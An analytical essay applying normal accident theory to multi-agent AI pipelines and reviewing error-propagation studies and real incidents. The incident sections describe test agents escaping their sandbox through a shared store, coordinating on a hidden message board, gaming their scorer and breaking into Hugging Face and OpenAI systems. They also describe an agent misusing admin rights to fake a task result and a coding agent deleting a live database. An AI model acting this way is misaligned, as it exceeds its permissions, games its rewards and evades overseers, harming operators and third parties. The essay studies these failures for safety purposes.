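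An agent that deploys by itself is complex and tightly coupled. It has the same complexity as the code agent, acts as soon as its own checks pass, and has authority over live systems. This puts it in the same quadrant of Perrow's chart as nuclear plants. That placement describes how its failures develop and doesn't imply that they would do as much harm.

All three designs could use the same language model. They differ mainly in what happens to the model's output, which fits Wang and colleagues' argument that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how people deploy it. A change that improves a design on one axis may worsen it on the other. Williams and Yampolskiy note that centralisation reduces complexity but tightens coupling, while decentralisation does the reverse. Routing every message in the shop's pipeline through the orchestrator would leave fewer hidden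 links between agents, but a fault in the orchestrator could then delay or corrupt everything.

### Attempts to measure complexity and coupling

Another analyst might place the three designs differently, and Perrow's theory has no agreed way to settle the disagreement. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), Hopkins objects that the theory's concepts are so poorly defined that it is unclear what the theory covers.

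Sources define coupling differently. Perrow's list emphasises delay, slack and substitutes. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short commentary on an aviation accident, defines tight coupling by how easily events in one part affect more distant parts. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, describes coupling as the strength of the connections between components. A pipeline that passes a wrong figure slowly but unchanged through ten agents counts as loosely coupled if the test is whether there was time to intervene, but as tightly coupled if the test is how easily the error spread.

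Perrow acknowledges that people can misjudge coupling. Many expected computer failures at the start of 2000 to set off others around the world. Extensive repairs beforehand prevented many failures, but those that occurred stayed isolated, so Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

Frederick Wolf tried to test the theory with measurements from oil refineries. His paper *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) points out that there had been very few tests since Perrow's book appeared. According to Sammarco, Wolf modelled a refinery as a set of processing units, their connecting pipes, and the points where pipes met or operators controlled the flow. He used the numbers of each, together with knowledge of the refining processes, to calculate an index of complexity, which represented the maximum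 number of states the refinery could be in. Refineries that combined high complexity with tight coupling had more fires, explosions, and accidental releases of hazardous substances.

In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01) between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases. He suggested that managers' budget decisions, as well as the production process, may cause tight coupling, which would matter for agent pipelines under similar cost pressure. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety* reports the same relationship while controlling for complexity and coupling, but its sample is the same size and covers the same years, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

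Wolf's results support the theory, but less strongly than the word "validated" suggests. A count of releases does not isolate system accidents, because a release may come from a single corroded pipe, which Perrow would call a component failure. An index that counts units and pipes also tends to rise with a refinery's size, and a larger refinery has more places to leak. Sammarco adds that the index applies only to refineries.

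Sammarco studied a computer system that controlled office lighting. He had 32 volunteers operate two simulated versions, one more complex than the other, and rate how predictable, observable and usable each was. He discarded the data from four volunteers as unreliable. In the first of three scenarios, the median predictability score was 2.42 out of 5 for the more complex version and 4.38 for the simpler one.

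He also drew the system's requirements as a diagram of which variables depended on which, and calculated 15 measures of its complexity. Five correlated with the volunteers' ratings, most strongly a count of the independent paths through part of the diagram. This suggests that some of the complexity Perrow described can be measured before anyone builds the system. But the study looked at only one system and recorded people's impressions rather than accidents, and its measures covered complexity but not coupling.

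Coupling in time should be easier to measure in an agent pipeline than in a refinery, because software can log when each action happened, and an investigator can often work out when a fault began. Complexity is harder to measure. Developers could use Sammarco's method of counting the paths through a diagram of the system, but their diagram would show only the links they knew about. A diagram of Wu's assistant would probably have left out the reserved file name that silenced it for 13 hours.

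## How far one fault travels between agents

Researchers can measure one part of coupling, the reach of a fault, fairly directly by planting a false claim in one agent and counting how many others in the pipeline come to rely on it. An earlier study of this kind by Huang, Zhou and colleagues, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025), tested how groups of agents held up when they included faulty ones.

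Two studies from 2026 observe how errors spread between agents and try to predict it. In some of their experiments, a single false claim reached every agent. A third study found that errors shrank as they passed along a chain. Most of this conflict can be explained by where the claim enters, whether it arrives with the authority of an instruction, and whether later agents have anything to check it against.

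### Treating a false claim as an infection

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim as something that agents catch from each other. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or relies on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. The model gives each agent a probability of having adopted the claim and updates that probability every round. It needs three inputs:

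- The map, *A*, records which agents read which other agents' output.
- The transmission rate, *β* (beta), is the probability that an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
- The recovery rate, *δ* (delta), is the probability that an agent drops the claim in one round, whether it forgets the claim, corrects itself or receives outside evidence.

If *s* is an agent's probability in the current round, its probability in the next round is:

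*(1 − δ) × s + (1 − s) × (probability that at least one source passes the claim on)*

The first half covers an agent that already held the claim and kept it, and the second half covers an agent that newly adopts it. Suppose β, the probability that an agent adopts the claim after reading one affected colleague, is 0.37. With two affected colleagues the probability is 1 − 0.63², or 0.60, and with four it is 0.84. This assumes that each exposure is an independent chance, which is doubtful, because an agent that can recognise the claim as false will probably do so however many colleagues repeat it.

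While few agents have adopted the claim, the formula simplifies, and the claim gains ground faster than it dies out if:

*β × ρ(A) > δ*

Here ρ(A) (rho), the spectral radius of the map, is the factor by which the number of routes grows with each extra step in the long run. In a two-way star of five agents, the hub messages four workers and each worker replies to the hub. The number of routes from the hub back to itself therefore quadruples every two steps, which is a factor of 2 per step. In a full mesh of five, every agent sends to four others, so the factor is 4. In a one-way chain, every route stops at the last agent, so the factor is 0.

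Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by giving one agent a random codeword and recording which other agents' output contained it. They ran each pattern 20 times for five rounds.

| Pattern of five agents | ρ | Estimated β | β × ρ | Estimated δ | Agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 0 | 100% |
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 1.48 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.005 | 92% |

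The codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents in the chain, even though the chain does not meet the condition for amplification. According to the paper's appendix, the chain's links ran in one direction only, so ρ was zero. The result is consistent with the mathematics, because the condition concerns growth that feeds on itself over repeated rounds, and a claim passes along a chain only once. That one pass is still enough to do damage if the last agent can release code or spend money. A developer who used the condition as a safety test would approve any strictly one-way pipeline, however readily its agents passed errors on.

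The condition also does little to distinguish between patterns that contain loops, because the estimated recovery rates were so close to zero that almost any loop would meet it. Such low rates are unsurprising for a codeword, since a meaningless string gives an agent nothing to correct. In another version of the chain, each link had a 30 per cent chance of also running backwards. One such link raises ρ to at least 1, yet the codeword reached slightly fewer agents (82 per cent). Xie and colleagues describe the measure based on this condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

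### Multiplying responses along each path

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, propose a method that handles chains as easily as loops. They call it REPA, for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents, and it works in four steps:

1. Run the same task twice, once normally and once with an error inserted.
2. Have a separate language model compare the two runs at each agent and score how much the agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance.
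3. Use many such pairs to estimate how strongly each agent's input responds to errors upstream, and how strongly its output responds to its input.
4. Multiply the responses along every path from the error to the final output, then add the paths together.

REPA can handle feedback loops because it treats each call to an agent as a separate point on the path, and a finished run has a finite number of calls.

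Suppose every hop passes on 0.8 of the error it receives. After four hops, 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, of the original error is left. If the error also reaches the final agent by a second path of the same length, the total is 0.82. A third path would bring it to 1.23, more than the original error, even though every hop weakened it. The real calculation replaces the 0.8 with a table of numbers, because one kind of error can turn into another on the way.

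The two models would combine those paths differently. REPA adds them to get 0.82 because it measures how much the content changes, and two changes can add up in one answer. If 0.41 were instead the probability of adopting a claim, as in the infection model, two independent paths would give 0.65, because an agent that has already adopted the claim can't adopt it again.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on six arrangements of agents, using three Qwen models and questions that required information from several documents. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly the final output responded to the inserted error and compared that ranking with REPA's. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. A direct regression, which predicts the final error from the initial one without using the intermediate steps, averaged 0.47.

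REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the final error. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for direct regression. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The scoring was also not fully blind, because the language model that compared the runs was told about the inserted error and instructed to ignore it. REPA therefore seems more useful for choosing the less susceptible of two designs than for estimating how much damage a fault will do.

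Like Sammarco's diagram, both models cover only known links. They also follow one fault at a time. The online shop's mispricing needed two faults that cancelled each other out in a test, and no transmission rate for either fault would have predicted it. In Perrow's terms, a false claim that travels down a known path and causes damage is a component failure accident. The models help show how far such a fault could travel, but they do little to predict which faults will combine.

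### Where the fault enters

Xie and colleagues then tested six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. They placed a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the standing instructions of one agent, usually the first to act. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, which was set up as a chain of four agents, an average of 89.2 per cent of agents adopted it. Some of the groups included a reviewer agent, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

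The notice spread at different speeds depending on how the agents were linked. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In stars, it reached many more agents as soon as the hub adopted it. In meshes, where all agents read a shared conversation, it reached nearly all of them within three messages. A chain therefore gives people or programs more time to catch a fault, though only slightly more with four agents.

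In a star, it mattered far more which agent received the notice first. When the notice started at the hub, it reached 100 per cent of agents in both star-shaped frameworks. When it started at a worker, it reached 15.9 per cent in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph. A worker's output can reach the other workers only through the hub, so a claim stops there if the hub doesn't repeat it. In a group of four, a claim that stayed with one worker would still affect 25 per cent of the agents. If the reported rates are shares of agents, the lower figures suggest that in many runs even the worker that received the notice didn't use it, perhaps because the hub never gave that worker anything to do.

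Yu and colleagues similarly found that errors did more harm when they reached every agent than when they reached only one. When they inserted a factual error into the input that the agents shared, the accuracy of final answers fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points. The shared input is a common-mode connection, so the agents that might have corrected each other all started from the same mistake.

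The arrangement of the agents also affected how much accuracy fell when the shared input was wrong. For one model, the drop was smallest in a group that revised its work through feedback, from 34 to 28 per cent. In a mesh, the same model's accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent. The largest of the three models was the most accurate in every arrangement before any error was inserted, but its groups still lost 21 to 33 percentage points, so a better model alone did not make a group robust.

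Adding layers between the workers and the hub can protect the hub. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models agents as a tree in which each agent summarises the work of those below it. If a job produces 100 findings, a single agent has to read all 100. With two layers, the top agent reads only ten summaries, so errors have fewer chances to enter the one context that lasts for the whole job. But summaries leave things out. Using records of agents at work, the paper estimates that each extra layer preserves only about 54 per cent of the findings that would otherwise have reached the top. The model assumes that findings survive independently of each other. It also implies that layers could hinder error correction, because a worker's warning is also a finding and could easily be lost on the way up.

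### Why the form of a claim matters

The 100 per cent figures are for a fault that was unusually likely to spread because it was in an agent's standing instructions. These tell the agent what to do and what to assume, so an agent that repeats a notice from them is behaving as intended. Xie and colleagues also inserted false claims into ordinary messages, in three sets of tasks covering data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. This time they counted how often the claim ended up in the finished work.

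A plainly stated claim got that far in no more than about 12 per cent of runs in nearly every combination of framework and task, although the rate reached 47 per cent in the mathematics tasks with MetaGPT, another chain. When the message presented the same claim as official or urgent, the rate rose to between 77 and 100 per cent in every framework except CrewAI, where it was between 32 and 52 per cent. LangGraph is a star like CrewAI, but its rate was close to 100 per cent under the same conditions. The pattern of links therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and how a framework assigns work and combines results must also matter.

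These results indicate that the online shop's pipeline is weak where the orchestrator copies the research agent's note into its instruction to the coding agent. The coding agent then receives a worker's claim as an order from the hub. Xie and colleagues did not test this step separately, but their results suggest that passing the note on as an unverified report, with a link to the documentation, would be safer than including it in the instruction.

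### A chain that reduced errors

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) appear to have found the opposite of Xie's result. They had chains of two or three agents answer questions on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own answer. The researchers split the answers into claims and gave each answer an error score from 0 to 1, based on how closely its claims matched reference facts and on a language model's judgement.

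The average error score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last in 250 runs with three agents, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in 250 runs with two. The researchers also followed individual claims from one answer to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2 per cent of them, made another 19.4 per cent less wrong, left 21.3 per cent as false as before, and made 7.3 per cent worse.

The fall in the score is partly a comparison between different models. LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct's average score across these runs is 0.272413, exactly the same as the average for the last agent in the three-agent chains. The other averages match in the same way, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. LLaMA might have scored better than GPT-5.3 in any position.

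Jamshidi and colleagues also tested the models in all six possible orders, which partly separates the two explanations. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first and between 0.326 and 0.338 when it wrote last. Reading earlier answers therefore seems to have helped the same model, but its average fell by only roughly 0.08 to 0.09, compared with 0.15 in the main result.

Factual accuracy, which the study measured separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chain even though the error score improved. A single agent scored 0.792. Later agents deleted 11.4 per cent of claims and wrongly altered or removed another 3.8 per cent that had been correct. The error score apparently improved partly because the answers contained fewer claims.

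### Why the results differ

The errors in the hallucination study were ordinary mistakes that the models made while answering, passed on without any instruction for the next agent to accept them. The closest equivalent in the experiments by Xie and colleagues is the plainly stated false claim, which also tended to disappear, so the two studies roughly agree on this point. The hallucination study was also designed to include deliberately inserted errors and chains of five and seven agents, which would have allowed a closer comparison, but the results section has no figures for either.

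The tasks differed in whether an agent could recognise the error. A language model is trained on a lot of text about photosynthesis, so a later agent can often correct an earlier one from memory. It can't know from memory whether a particular project has moved to a new data source, so it can reject a false notice about the move only if it has some way to look up the truth. A reviewer that reads only the other agents' messages has no way to do this. Errors in the hallucination study also varied by topic, with an average score of 0.265 for photosynthesis and 0.487 for black holes.

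Much of the remaining conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Xie and colleagues tracked one claim and counted how many agents adopted it, while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer. Suppose a first answer contains ten claims, four of them false, and later agents correct two of the false claims and delete a third. Averaged over the whole answer, the share of false claims drops from 40 to 11 per cent, but a study that tracked only the fourth false claim would report that it had reached every agent.

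The more relevant measure depends on how the output is used. The average number of errors is a reasonable guide for a report that a person will read. But the shop's pipeline acts on its output, and a single surviving claim about dollars and cents causes the whole loss. For a developer of such a pipeline, whether the worst claim gets through matters more than how many claims are wrong on average.

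These experiments give some evidence about what makes faults more or less likely to spread, but none shows how often faults spread in pipelines that people use. The groups were small, the researchers chose most of the errors, and the tasks were far shorter than the work many companies now give to agents.

### Stopping the spread

Xie and colleagues argue that a false claim becomes harder to reverse as later work builds on it. In their test, agents had already produced 1 round of false content when the researchers intervened at step two, 2.9 rounds at step four and 3.9 at step six. That count rises almost by definition, since a later correction leaves more time for errors to accumulate. The result shows that delay increases the amount of work to check or redo, but not that a late correction is less likely to succeed.

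They also built a defence that screens messages between agents. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record, and sends back any that contradict it, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. What happens to the remaining claims depends on the setting:

- "Speed" passes them on with a label saying that they are uncertain.
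- "Balanced" checks them against outside evidence if they come from an influential agent, such as one that combines other agents' results.
- "Strict" checks all of them.

The comparison below covers three frameworks, one for each pattern of links, and averages results across plain and disguised false claims. It also includes three alternatives: agents that review their own messages, a guard called AGrail that evaluates whole messages, and a control-flow guard (CFG) that checks whether each handover between agents follows a permitted route. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and providers usually charge by the token.

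| Defence | Final work free of the claim | Also usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Screening, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Screening, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Screening, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| CFG | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

AGrail and CFG kept the false claim out of most results but usually left no usable work, so a study that reported only how often the claim got through would have made them look fairly good. Among the screening settings, Speed used the fewest tokens and provided most of the benefit. Moving from Speed to Strict nearly tripled token use and raised the share of safe, usable results by five percentage points.

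Detecting false claims barely helped unless the screen could also block them. When Xie and colleagues removed the blocking step from the Strict setting, 3.1 per cent of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence. Screening without blocking still used nearly five times as many tokens as running with no defence.

Screening worked mainly by reducing transmission. In one set of runs with LangGraph, the Speed setting lowered the estimated β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents affected at the end fell from 80 to 18 per cent. However, β × ρ still exceeded δ. According to the amplification condition, the claim was still spreading, but the work finished before it reached many agents. A longer job with the same defence might end with more agents affected.

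Some results were also weaker than the averages. When a message to LangGraph presented the claim as urgent, all three settings kept it out of only 77 per cent of results. The outside evidence came partly from a knowledge base that the researchers built, and a company may not have one that covers its own projects. The record of confirmed claims could also cause a common-mode failure. If the screen confirms a false claim, it will treat later repetitions of that claim as supported, and it may send back a correct message for contradicting it.

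Yu and colleagues tried using the spread of an error to find its source. They disabled some of the agents in a group by replacing their instructions so that they produced only a placeholder, then allowed each repair method to restore one agent. Their method, REPA, estimates how much of the decline in an agent's output came from the agents before it, and picks the agent with the largest unexplained decline. Disabling the agents cut accuracy to about 17 per cent. Restoring the agent that REPA picked raised it to about 31 per cent, close to the 32 per cent of a healthy group. REPA did better than choosing the agent whose output had changed most, which can easily be one that is only passing on another agent's fault.

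The method looked for missing work, which is easier to find than a false claim. It also had a healthy run of the same task for comparison, which the operators of a live pipeline would seldom have. Because it counted any substantive answer as present, even a wrong one, it could detect an agent that had stopped doing its job but would have missed a research agent that confidently reported the wrong currency unit.

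## Whether recent agent incidents were system accidents

Unlike experiments with planted faults, real incidents can show whether faults combine on their own in working systems, provided the people involved have published enough detail. OpenAI and Amazon have done so for two large failures and one very small one.

### A four-part test

Four questions follow from Perrow's definitions:

1. Did several things fail?
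2. Did the failures interact in a way that the designers had not anticipated?
3. Did the interaction develop before the operators could understand and stop it?
4. Did tight coupling carry the damage further?

For a clear system accident, the answer to all four questions is yes. If the answer to the second is no, Perrow would call the event a component failure accident.

The second question is the hardest to answer fairly, because almost any interaction looks predictable afterwards. Records from before the event offer some protection against hindsight, because an alert or design document that described the interaction shows that somebody had anticipated it.

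### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research.

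The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But they all drew software packages from a shared store, and they began using it as a message board. Many had been given tasks that may have no solution. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them.

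METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse this material and warns that its analysis probably still contains some of their errors.

A false belief helped cause the attack. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks properly. From a research paper about ExploitGym, they inferred that a second check would read their logs and reject such answers. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check. The agents still spent days looking for ways to get past it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how it worked. Like the notice in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, the false belief spread among agents that could not easily check it.

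OpenAI's timeline includes several warnings before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message in the store | No recorded response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | At about this time, an internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Responders followed an alert to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
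| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it became unavailable | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the store and let testing resume |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started new message boards | No recorded response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, which then cut them off | No recorded response |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Responders followed an alert, stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

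Several things clearly failed. Unsolvable tasks kept agents searching for other routes, the shared store let them find each other, and its software had flaws its maker didn't know about. The staff let the test continue after the June alert.

In May, these failures interacted in a new way. The store was designed to supply software, not to let agents coordinate. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming (2026)*, by a writer who works on software reliability, says the main lesson is that agents can behave in ways no human would have expected.

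Some people already knew about the interaction by July, because the responders to the June alert had identified both the message board and the agents' use of the store to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been rare, but the behaviour that drove it was becoming more common, since OpenAI also found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs behind the main model.

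Whether the operators could have understood the problem in time depends on which operators one means. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance in early July. This is the conflict Perrow described between central and local control, since the people who had seen the odd signals did not have the broadest authority to act. But two weeks passed between the June alert and the break-in, whereas the crew at Three Mile Island had only a couple of hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Sociologists use the term "normalization of deviance" for coming to treat such warnings as routine.

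People understood the attack far too late. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack about nine days after it began, and only after an alert about different activity inside its own systems. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, methods that already existed could have prevented the attack.

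The agents were tightly coupled, because a discovery posted on the message board was immediately available to every agent that read it. METR found that after one agent confirmed a way to extract data from Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours. Coupling between the test and OpenAI's staff was much looser, because a test of a model's abilities can be delayed, as the pause in early July showed. However, OpenAI had no quick way to halt one type of test across the whole company.

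The events of May therefore look like the start of a system accident. The July attack is a weaker example, because letting the test continue after the June alert was arguably an avoidable mistake, like those that led Perrow not to call Chernobyl and Bhopal system accidents.

### The case for calling it a normal accident

The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), published nine days before the two reports, takes the opposite view. It argues that accidents are essentially inevitable in technology this complex, even when it is managed flawlessly. It also argues that society should expect incidents like this one and even welcome them, because they expose weaknesses before someone deliberately exploits them.

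The commentary's model is the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experimental program that copied itself between computers. A bug made it spread out of control to about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. The incident led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team, which helped organisations coordinate their defences. Perrow wanted society to consider redesigning or abandoning its most dangerous systems, but according to the commentary, society may reasonably prefer an occasional accident to rebuilding the technology.

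The comparison supports the commentary's advice about emergency response better than it supports the label "system accident". A bug in one program is close to a component failure, and the commentary doesn't test the incident against Perrow's criteria. The later reports show that staff had several chances to intervene, which makes it harder to argue that the incident was inevitable. They also cast doubt on the idea that small accidents are useful lessons, because OpenAI had warnings from minor incidents in May, June and early July and the attack still happened.

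### Whether agents with goals fit the theory

A deeper objection is that an agent pursuing a goal can search for gaps in its surroundings and deliberately combine them. The parts in Perrow's examples do not look for each other's weaknesses. At Three Mile Island, for instance, the misleading control-room light did not cause the relief valve to stick open. In an agent incident, a set of faults that looks like bad luck may be the result of the agent's search.

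There is strong evidence that the agents were searching. When OpenAI rebuilt the store, it closed the routes it knew about, but agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the new store came online. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and it classified 97 as interested in the program that would score their work. Agents often recognised that the attack was not part of the task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

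Agents searching for gaps in a system's defences are more likely to succeed if they share what they find. Suppose an attack requires two gaps, and each agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding each one. An agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding both. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one finds both is about 11 per cent. If the agents share their discoveries, one can find the first gap and another the second, and the chance that the group finds both is over 99.99 per cent. A designer who wrongly assumed the agents were isolated would badly underestimate the risk.

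Normal accident theory has always included people, who pursue goals as agents do. The operators at Three Mile Island deliberately reduced the cooling water, for reasons that seemed good at the time. Perrow also did not assume that parts fail independently, and he lists common-mode connections among the features of complex systems. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded that model for taking forbidden shortcuts. On this reading, the tendency to search for gaps was a design fault shared by every copy of the model.

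Some critics think talk of the agents' motives has gone too far. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, objects to a podcaster calling the groups of agents successive "AI civilisations". Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, prefers the dry style of an accident report and calls the attack more a systems problem than an alignment problem, meaning that the problem lies more in the system around the model than in the model's aims.

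Later experiments by OpenAI give this view some support. When its researchers ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its ordinary products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that what the agents pursued depended heavily on the system around them. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated them.

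Normal accident theory explains how the opportunity arose better than it explains what the agents did with it. Impossible tasks and a shared store interacted in a way nobody had planned. Once agents were searching together, a designer would have done better to treat them as attackers who would find any gap than to estimate how often two faults might coincide.

### The AWS outage

An October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing services to other companies, fits normal accident theory more closely. By AWS's account, conventional automation caused the failure, rather than an AI agent.

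Shortly before midnight on 19 October, DynamoDB, a widely used AWS database service, became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the problem to the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up the network address for a name. A program called the Planner regularly produced new lists of addresses, or plans, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied them. The copies worked independently so that one could continue if another failed.

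1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor put one of them into effect.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had not repeated its check, which was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor started its routine clean-up of very old plans and deleted the one that the first had just put into effect.

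DynamoDB's name now led to no address at all, and the deletion left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

Each program ran as written, and the damage came from the order of events. The programs still had a fault, which AWS calls a "latent defect". A check that can go out of date before a program acts on it is a well-known type of programming error, and a careful reviewer might have found it. But the failure also required a long delay, a newer plan and a clean-up at just the wrong moment, an interaction AWS calls unlikely.

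Engineers identified the DNS records as the cause within 50 minutes and had restored them all by 2:25 a.m. The diagnosis was fairly quick, but customers had lost their connections as soon as the addresses disappeared, and other services were also failing by then.

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, relied on DynamoDB to check its physical machines. During the outage, the permits that let EC2 manage those machines gradually expired. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 tried to renew the permits, but there were so many that they expired again before it could finish. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually reduced the incoming work and restarted some of the machines that managed the permits.

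The recovery then created a backlog of network settings. New servers went into use before their settings arrived, so automatic health checks kept rejecting working equipment. This removed useful capacity until engineers switched off part of the automation at 9:36 a.m. The event ended at 2:20 p.m., nearly 12 hours after the original fault was repaired.

For the outage, the answer to all four questions is yes, with some doubt about the second. The outage also included a component failure. For about an hour and a half, customers around the world could not use one type of login to query Redshift, a data analysis service, because the software relied on systems in Northern Virginia to process it. AWS calls this a defect, and engineers could have predicted the failure from a diagram of Redshift's dependencies.

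### A missing permission limit

OpenAI's report also describes a much simpler failure. During training, an agent had to publish a post with a particular "updated" time on a practice social media site. The site had no control for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time. The training system then rewarded it for completing the task.

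The event involved two faults, a task that could not be done as intended and a browser with far more authority than it needed. Their combination was easy to anticipate, because a program with administrator rights can change whatever an administrator can, and giving each program only the rights it needs is a basic rule of computer security. The event therefore fails the second question, and OpenAI reports no damage outside the task, so Perrow would probably call it an incident instead of an accident. The coding agent that deleted a live database in nine seconds did far more harm, but it had a similar problem, an access token with unnecessary permissions.

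Rewarding the agent for a shortcut that the browser's excessive rights allowed could teach the model to look for similar shortcuts in later tasks, although nobody can say how much this one task contributed. Training can therefore connect a small fault in one environment to an agent's behaviour in another.

### How the classification affects the remedy

For a component failure, repairing the component is usually enough. OpenAI could remove the browser's administrator rights, and AWS could make Redshift's login independent of one region. Both repairs are specific and easy to test.

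Repairing individual faults works less well after a system accident, because other combinations of faults remain. In early July, OpenAI closed the known routes by changing the store, but agents found a new one in less than two days. After the attack, the company removed the store from that research environment, which eliminated the connection. It is also adding separate layers of network control so that one failure no longer opens a path to the internet.

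AWS similarly planned to do more than correct the faulty check. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could add protections against wrong plans. To loosen the coupling, it is limiting how much capacity a failed health check can remove and slowing new work when queues grow long. These limits should help even if a different fault starts the next outage.

Unlike a relief valve, the searching agents also need to be trained not to break rules. Their developers can remove impossible tasks and stop rewarding forbidden shortcuts, and OpenAI says it will train its models against unauthorised actions. But a developer who is unsure whether the training has worked still needs defences that work even if it hasn't.

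Where people had warnings and did not act, changing who can stop the work may matter more than changing the technology. In June, the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Calling the whole incident a normal accident could obscure this relatively easy remedy.

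### Which incidents become public

The way these cases became public probably exaggerates the importance of tight coupling. AWS commits to publishing a summary when a problem has a broad and significant effect on customers. If two Enactors had clashed in the same way but the next plan had repaired the damage, the public would probably never have heard about it. OpenAI disclosed the agents' earlier activity only after the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July. Failures that stay small usually become known only when someone like Wu decides to document them.

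The companies also control much of the evidence. OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation, agreed with METR on the seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's earlier training incidents. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

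These limits matter most for the third question, because almost all the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes from OpenAI. A company may prefer to describe an accident as a rare coincidence, since that sounds less like negligence. But OpenAI's report includes the advice not to stop the test in June, and a company is unlikely to invent a detail that makes it look worse.

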